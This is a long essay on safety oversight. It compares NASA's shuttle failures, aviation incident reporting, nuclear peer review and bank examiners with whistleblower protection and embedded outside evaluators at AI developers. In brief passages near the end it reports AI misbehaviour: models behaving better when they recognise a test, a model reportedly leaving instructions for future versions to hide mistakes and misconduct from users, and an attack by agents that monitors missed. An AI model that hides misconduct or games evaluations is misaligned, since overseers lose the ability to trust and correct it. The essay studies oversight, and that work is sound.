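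On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it. After a large piece struck a booster the previous October, managers let the next flights go ahead without fixing the problem. They had come to regard foam damage as something to repair between flights.

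Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme's managers had asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. NASA had also fixed 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section of the space station, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to it. Vaughan, who worked with the board, saw many similarities to Challenger in these events, although different people were now in charge.

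The Rogers Commission had tried to prevent this by recommending a safety office at NASA headquarters that reported directly to the agency's head, and NASA created one in 1986. However, the board found that this office had little direct authority over the safety staff at the space centres. The shuttle programme paid for their work and so in effect decided how much of it to buy. One official represented both the programme and the safety organisation that was supposed to check it. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements. More than 3,000 critical parts were flying on waivers, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

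A safety officer in that position lacked the independence that Woods later put first among his requirements. She could raise a concern, but her budget came from the manager who would have to delay a launch because of it.

### NASA's technical authority since 2005

The board's main remedy was a technical authority, modelled partly on the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The authority would take over responsibility for waivers from the shuttle programme. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also asked NASA to give the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff.

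NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer. Within two years, the agency had changed the design so that separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health worked at the space centres, with a route of appeal up to the head of NASA. The change brought the authorities closer to the engineers doing the work, but also closer to the programmes.

The best early test of this authority came before a launch in July 2006. Foam had fallen from the tank again on the previous flight, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their opposition to launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing publicly that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the space station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and the flight returned safely. Their objection didn't stop the launch, but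 unlike the Thiokol engineers' objection, it reached the person who made the decision.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that NASA's organisational changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. Better foam and inspections in orbit also contributed to the safe record.

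The system faced another test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station for NASA. Helium leaked and five thrusters failed during the approach. NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days, but the capsule stayed in space for 93. NASA then brought it back empty, against Boeing's advice, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX craft the following March.

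In February 2026 NASA classified Boeing's Starliner test flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, which also includes both shuttle disasters. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that investigators blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the hardware. According to the news aggregator Particle's *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the goal of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. Particle's *NASA Labels Boeing Starliner Test a Type A Mishap* (2026) adds that he cited weak oversight and "program advocacy".

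NASA had technical authorities throughout this period, but they did not stop the agency's wish for a second supplier from influencing its engineering judgements. The system worked better once the capsule was in orbit, when NASA chose a long and embarrassing delay over a risky return. It is easier to be cautious after a thruster has failed publicly than before a launch, when the danger is only predicted.

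### Warning signs and proposed protections

Before both shuttle disasters, engineers were asked to prove that there was danger. Before the MAX crashes, colleagues likewise expected the representative to prove that his worry was justified. Managers can listen for this in meetings. A colleague may reasonably say "Show me that it will fail" out of curiosity, but it is a bad standard for approving a launch.

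Each organisation also relied on outdated safety assessments. NASA reused old assessments of foam and O-rings as the damage accumulated, and Boeing kept its assessment of MCAS after making the software four times as strong. An AI developer would make Boeing's mistake if it tested an agent that could only read files, then let it send emails and run programs without repeating the hazard analysis.

In all three cases, the objection also stopped at a middle level, among people who had a deadline to meet. Everyone could see from the countdown clocks that managers least wanted to hear about delays, though the clocks did not cause the accidents.

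| Inquiry | Main protection it proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers Commission (Challenger), 1986 | A headquarters safety office that reports to the head of NASA | NASA created it, but safety staff at the centres still depended on the shuttle programme's money |
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003 | A technical authority with its own funding, in sole charge of waivers | NASA set it up in 2005, then spread it across the space centres |
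| House committee (737 MAX), 2020 | Disclosure of test results like the 10-second response, and stronger FAA oversight | Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about automatic flight controls and banned interference with the FAA's representatives |
| Expert panel on Boeing, 2024 | Investigations outside the complainant's own chain of command, and a review of whether company supervisors should help to audit the representatives | The FAA accepted all the recommendations |
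| Starliner investigation, 2026 | Technical fixes before another crewed flight, and accountability for leaders | NASA has promised both |

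## Getting problems reported and fixed: aviation's reporting systems

After a test flight in 2016, the Boeing representative raised concerns about MCAS with colleagues, but the concerns went no further. An airline pilot with similar concerns can report them to NASA, which has no power over her or her employer.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the pilots for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

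The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which does not regulate aviation, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA funds it.

Suppose a first officer, the junior of an airliner's two pilots, mishears a controller and sets the wrong altitude in the autopilot, so the aircraft climbs 600 feet too high. She fills in a NASA form explaining what happened and why, with her name and phone number on a strip at the top. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the form and may phone her for details. If she has described a hazard that could be removed, such as two nearby waypoints with similar-sounding names, NASA alerts the FAA office, airport or manufacturer responsible, but can't make them act. Controllers,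 mechanics and cabin crew can file reports too.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date, posts it back to her and keeps no copy. It also removes the airline's name and other details that could identify her from her report. Many of the reports go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA prints some in a monthly newsletter.

If the FAA learns about the altitude error from radar and opens a case, she can use the strip to show that she filed a report within 10 days. The FAA will then not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she broke the rule by accident, the error did not show her to be unqualified, and the agency has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on her record. Its rules also bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence against her.

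The system excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names left in. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in the years before the pandemic. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

These numbers do not measure how often things go wrong. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or a newsletter may have made pilots more aware of it. The waiver also encourages people to report whatever the FAA might punish, so a hazard that involves no rule violation may produce fewer reports.

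Problems can also be reported and still go unfixed. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had already reported close encounters with helicopters there to ASRS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had these data but did not close the helicopter route until after the collision.

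### Airline programmes and the limits of forgiveness

Because NASA removes the names, nobody can send the first officer for more training or ask her airline to rewrite a checklist. Airlines began to address this in the 1990s with Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee reviews every report. The committee usually has one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA.

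The members have to agree on whether to accept a report. If they accept it, the FAA imposes no penalty and the airline does not punish the employee who filed it. They can require her to take extra training, and she loses the protection if she refuses. They can't accept reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety, but the airline can't decide by itself that an inconvenient report shows such disregard.

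The programmes depend on goodwill between the parties. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on protection from discipline, and restoring it took months.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason gave the best-known method for separating honest error from recklessness. He wanted a "just culture", in which people report freely because they know how the two are distinguished. Investigators using his method ask whether the person meant to cause harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a rule. If she did break a rule, they ask whether anyone could have followed it. Finally, they apply the substitution test by asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in her place.

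If a night-shift mechanic signs for two people's checks because the airline has staffed the shift with one person for months, another mechanic would probably do the same, and the airline should fix the staffing. If she signs for both because she does not want to wait for an available colleague, she is taking a risk she could easily avoid.

Reason's test judges people by what they did, not by how it turned out. ASRS does not fully follow it, because a pilot whose slip leads to an accident loses protection she would otherwise have kept. Excluding accidents is understandable, though, because investigators need to know who was involved in a crash.

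### Teaching people to speak up, and captains to listen

A report helps the next crew. During a flight, the first officer has to persuade the captain beside her.

On 28 December 1978, United flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but never insisted on landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. The NTSB recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and "participative management" training for captains. United began a full training programme in 1981, and this approach became known as crew resource management.

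Junior pilots learn to raise a concern in steps. A first officer gets the captain's attention, states the problem ("we have 15 minutes of fuel"), proposes a solution ("we should land now") and asks whether the captain agrees. This is harder to miss than a remark about the fuel gauge. Captains learn to say before take-off that they want to hear about mistakes, and to ask for others' views before giving their own. Crews then fly a whole simulated flight in which things go wrong, and discuss a recording of it with an instructor.

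Training both captains and junior crew matters, because otherwise the junior person has to overcome the captain's resistance as well as their own nerves. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers Boisjoly and Thompson were assertive enough, but the executives decided without asking the engineers for their view.

After a DC-10's tail engine burst in 1989, the captain credited crew resource management training for the way his crew handled the emergency. An off-duty instructor came forward from the cabin and steered with the throttles, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Accidents like this are too rare to show how much the training reduces risk. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) reported in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that the training generally improved pilots' attitudes and behaviour, but that some pilots rejected it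 and the gains faded without refresher courses. Hospitals have since adapted the training for surgical teams.

### How CAST turns reports into fixes

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together the FAA and other government agencies, aircraft and engine makers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. It grew out of a White House commission that followed two 1996 airliner crashes that killed 340 people. In February 1997 the commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years, and CAST adopted the same figure as its target for reducing fatality risk.

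A CAST team starts with a group of similar accidents and traces the events that led to each one. It then lists possible fixes and estimates how likely each would have been to prevent each accident. A fix that would have had a 60% chance of preventing a crash, installed on half the fleet, counts as 30%. If another fix counts as 20% against the same crash, the two together count as 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), not 50%, because sometimes both would have worked. The team also considers cost and feasibility. Each organisation in CAST then takes on its share of the work, usually without waiting for a rule to require it.

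One early target was the kind of accident that destroyed TWA 514, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Manufacturers and airlines installed equipment that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and warns the pilots. Airlines changed their training, and the FAA introduced approaches with a steady descent to replace those with a stepped descent. The FAA also required the equipment by 2005.

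CAST later gained access to pooled data from many airlines, including employees' reports and recordings from normal flights, which let it look for hazards before they caused a crash. For example, analysts noticed that crews repeatedly got terrain warnings near airports in northern California, and the FAA adjusted the altitudes that controllers used there. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own review body, also passes lessons between plants.

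The FAA and CAST report that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The industry usually measures fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. For example, if everyone dies in one accident and 20 of 100 people die in another, the total is 1.2. Over 10 million flights, that gives 0.12 per million.

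The 83% is therefore the fall in risk across the whole system, and the FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST. Airlines were replacing old aircraft. Many small commuter airlines had come under the stricter rules for large airlines in 1997, and crew resource management had become compulsory. Flying was also becoming safer elsewhere. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020) that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007.

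If American risk would have halved anyway, as the world's did, the remaining fall would be from 50% of the old level to 17%, or about two-thirds. That is a rough guide at best, because other countries adopted some of the same fixes. The American figure also depends on a handful of crashes. The commission set the target just after a very bad year, and the period ended weeks before a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. CAST probably made flying safer, but the 83% fall doesn't show by how much.

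CAST aimed to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. The helicopter collision happened in 2025, and the hazard behind it had been visible in the data for years.

### What staff at AI developers can report

AI has no neutral body like NASA to collect reports from staff at every developer and remove their names. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities and threats. Unlike CAST, it does not include regulators or employees' unions.

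Legal protection for individual employees has slowly improved. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to VentureBeat, their requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal.

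California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects employees who have good reason to believe that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the work is legal. But it covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and it protects only certain disclosures, which do not include those made to outside evaluators such as METR.

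A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through in late September, but it was still pending in early November.

| Route | What someone can report | Who receives it | Protection |
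|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, for comparison | Any unsafe event or condition except accidents and crimes | NASA | NASA removes the name, and the FAA waives most penalties for accidental violations |
| California's law | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | Retaliation is illegal, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
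| The federal bill | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a danger | Federal officials, Congress or the employer | Retaliation would be illegal if the bill passed |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever the company allows staff to discuss | Groups such as METR and Apollo Research | Depends on the company's rules |

These laws help someone who has concluded that her employer is dangerous and is prepared to defend that belief in court. The first officer who climbed 600 feet too high has not concluded that the airline is dangerous. An AI engineer in a similar position might have left a test environment connected to the internet for an hour and noticed that no safeguard prevented it. She has at most a duty to tell her manager, and she may fear for her job if she does.

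Some employees have warned managers about problems beyond their own mistakes. In late October, 20 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Altman, citing a New York Times report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Around the time of the letter, OpenAI said its new monitors, rerun on the records of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

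### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni is about what staff may tell outsiders. Some of the fullest evidence comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. All three researchers had argued that developers should keep models' written reasoning visible, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni had helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He told the newspaper that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had drafted a similar proposal, and that he had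 removed company secrets before sharing his own.

OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking confidential information to the site, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

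Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissals to outside evaluators. In the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

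In its first statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company later told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. In OpenAI's 9 October statement, reproduced by The Indian Express, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but did not describe it.

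OpenAI has reasons to keep quiet. Employment cases involve private information, and describing what somebody leaked could repeat the leak. Disappearing messages also make it hard for investigators to clear an innocent person. But because OpenAI has never said which act it found unacceptable, its remaining employees can't tell which of their own habits might get them dismissed.

Korbak said that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them, using them would pass Reason's substitution test, and OpenAI should have changed its rule and told everyone. Passing a secret model design to a journalist would fail the test however good the motive. The research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which sounds like Reason's line, but OpenAI alone decided which side of it the researchers were on. An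 airline would have had to convince a union representative and an FAA inspector.

Staff who see a dismissal like this have a reason to keep quiet even if OpenAI was right. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight committees, Balesni wrote in September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development. Outsiders investigating an incident learn little from such opinions. They need to know which monitor failed and when, and employees can no longer be sure how much of that they may discuss.

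The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open exchange with outside safety researchers. OpenAI says it strongly agrees. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups, which *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) treats as an early test of OpenAI's good faith.

Some rules have since appeared. Anthropic tells staff they should share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model designs, so employees can check the list before they speak. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and that formal conversations must go on record. The terms that thezvi quotes also bar Apollo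 from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Those terms protect OpenAI's secrets and let readers know when something is missing. But managers could learn from a record of each formal conversation who raised a problem, whereas NASA's procedure keeps the reporter's name from the people who could punish her.

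The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and it still says publicly that it dismissed the three for mishandling information. By early December, Apollo's head of research was publicly disputing how much access OpenAI had given his team.

An AI developer could set up a committee like the airlines' without waiting for Congress. Its members might be a manager, a representative chosen by the staff, and an outside evaluator with permission to see the evidence. Wang's case would have been a manageable first case. The committee would have asked whether she had requested the removal of her access, what else she opened, and how quickly she reported the message, and it could have answered most of those questions from the company's computer records.

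## Letting outside reviewers work inside the company: nuclear plants, banks and AI developers

Pilots choose whether to tell NASA about their mistakes. An outside reviewer working inside a company can also notice problems that nobody reports, but the company has to let her in, and it may also choose her, pay her and edit what she writes. American nuclear plants and large banks have had such reviewers for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting them in the autumn of 2026.

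### Reviews by people from other plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and "peers", such as shift managers and maintenance supervisors on loan from other companies' plants.

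The team watches people work. For example, a peer who runs a control room in another state might stand at the back during a night shift and see an operator silence an alarm without telling his colleagues. If her own crew used to do the same, she knows that it matters and how they stopped. The team discusses what it sees with the plant's managers during the visit, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. At the end, INPO presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, with an unpublished grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

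A bad grade costs a utility money, because its insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The utilities jointly own that insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and requires INPO membership. Chief executives also cared what their peers thought of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's latest grades, by name.

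Embarrassment alone did not always work. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result until the federal regulator, the NRC, shut the plant down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's leaders and their recovery plan, and the two top executives left in 1988.

### Why rivals cooperate, and what secrecy costs

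After Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility faced new requirements, although only one had melted a core. Federal law also makes the companies share the bill for a very large accident, and each could owe more than $150 million for every reactor it runs. Even a utility with excellent operators therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the country's worst-run plant, which explains Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*.

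It also helped that most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers, so a company gave up little competitive advantage by lending a manager to review another company's plant.

AI developers share the first of these conditions to some extent. The Hugging Face attack involved only OpenAI's agents, but less than three months later six companies signed a White House agreement that included independent evaluations. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting researcher from a rival would see their most important secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without working in each other's offices. Non-profit groups and specialist firms are easier to host.

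INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that managers admit more to reviewers who will not publish. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument in 1992, when it let the NRC withhold INPO reports requested by a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project. The court ruled this way partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such material.

As a result, people who live near a plant can't find out its grade, and independent researchers can't check whether good grades predict fewer accidents. Reactors did become more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

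*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power for lessons about AI. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing the most advanced systems, because they can draw on developers' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. It takes four lessons from each industry and makes five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

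The evidence consists of regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. It shows how INPO and CAST worked, but not how safe flying or nuclear power would have become without them. Both industries also had a strong regulator, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, is a member of CAST. Offshore oil is a less encouraging case. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create a body like INPO and to keep it separate from their lobbying association, the American Petroleum Institute, but the companies set up their safety centre inside the association.

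### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

INPO's teams leave after two weeks, but the NRC keeps resident inspectors at the plants, normally at least two at each site. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the security and radiation precautions. The utility must give them rent-free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

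A resident inspector reads the control-room log in the morning, sits in on the planning meeting and decides for herself which pump test to watch. A worker worried about a weld can tell her, and federal law forbids the company to punish him for it. She can't order the operators to shut the reactor down, but she reports to a regional office of the NRC, which can cite the company for a violation, fine it or close the plant. The NRC publishes its inspection reports. Utilities pay the agency for its inspectors' hours, but the agency sets their salaries, so a plant manager can't cut them in retaliation.

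Inspectors can stay at one site for up to seven years. The agency also restricts their social contact with plant staff, which takes some effort in a small town where inspectors' and operators' children may go to the same school.

Reviewers with full access may still not look in the right place. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin layer of stainless steel still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither the resident inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had caught it. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC should have found it, but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's condition.

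### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks. Each team follows one bank all year and can ask for almost any record. The examiners grade banks from 1 to 5, as INPO does with plants. Both sets of grades are secret and affect insurance premiums, in the banks' case for deposit insurance. Unlike INPO, the Federal Reserve and the OCC can order a bank to change its practices and fine it if it refuses.

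The OCC changes the lead examiner at each large bank every five years. A former senior examiner has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank she recently supervised. These rules exist because people who spend years working inside another organization tend to adopt its staff's view of what is normal.

The best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that they deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their conclusions until everyone could agree. One employee said he had seen this capture by the banks set in within three weeks of starting the job.

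If that employee was right, a five-year limit comes far too late, and the cause is partly in the examiners' own office. Beim therefore recommended hiring people who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so. The New York Fed hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, whom it sent to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. They fired her after seven months. The New York Fed denied that the firing was connected to her finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

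Interviews at one institution can't separate the effect of a long stay from that of a timid employer. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) comes closer by analysing almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. The drop on repeat visits could also mean that factories had fixed what the auditor found last time, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

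*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether it matters who chooses and pays auditors. The researchers randomly divided several hundred industrial plants into two groups. In one, each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor, as usual. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the second group mostly told the truth, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

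Oversight can also fail when there are many reviewers and they have legal powers. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost about $6 billion, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners. After an international review questioned the value of working inside banks, the OCC moved many of its examiners back to its own offices. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the usual number for similar banks. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in its own review that supervisors had seen the problems and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

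### Why evaluators want to arrive before the model is finished

AI developers let outsiders test their models long before they let them work inside the company. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before GPT-5 was released, outsiders tested it for deception, hacking ability and the capacity to work alone for long periods. They ran these tests before launch and mostly from outside the company.

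Apollo Research argues that testing the finished product comes too late, for reasons reported in TecnoAndroid's Italian news article *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Developers use their models internally for months before release, and a model can do damage during that use or during training, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Apollo found in earlier work with OpenAI, so a clean result on the finished product is weak evidence that it is safe.

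The explanation for a model's behaviour may also lie in its training records. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, gave the example of a model that never resists when testers try to shut it down. An outsider can't tell whether the model accepts being shut down in general or whether its developer trained it on that test. OpenAI recently described how its model GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide mistakes and misconduct from users. A test of the finished model might well have missed this, since a tester might have taken the small number of reported mistakes as a good sign.

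Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. Its researchers go further and suggest that outsiders inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's own staff took a week to realise what had happened. An outside evaluator would have helped if that test had been within her remit and someone had acted on what she said.

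### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster that carried Reuters' report, describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the networks).

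Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove material that falls into a few narrow categories, which match what METR is not supposed to see. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of material removed without revealing the content. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would also describe the limits of its access.

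These terms were negotiated. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is alone at the top of a three-level scheme:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow question to investigate | Only with Anthropic's approval |
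| Middle | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | As at the middle level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but a reviewer who hopes to move up a level has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat researchers removed that kind of incentive by deciding the auditors' assignments themselves.

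METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions.

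On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a less comfortable finding for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

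That project began before the embedded evaluators arrived, and McCandlish treats it as separate, but it previews a problem with the October terms. A list of what is speeding up Anthropic's research isn't customer data or legal advice, and much of it may not be architecture either. If Anthropic redacts such a list from the embedded team's first report, the redaction categories are wider than they sound.

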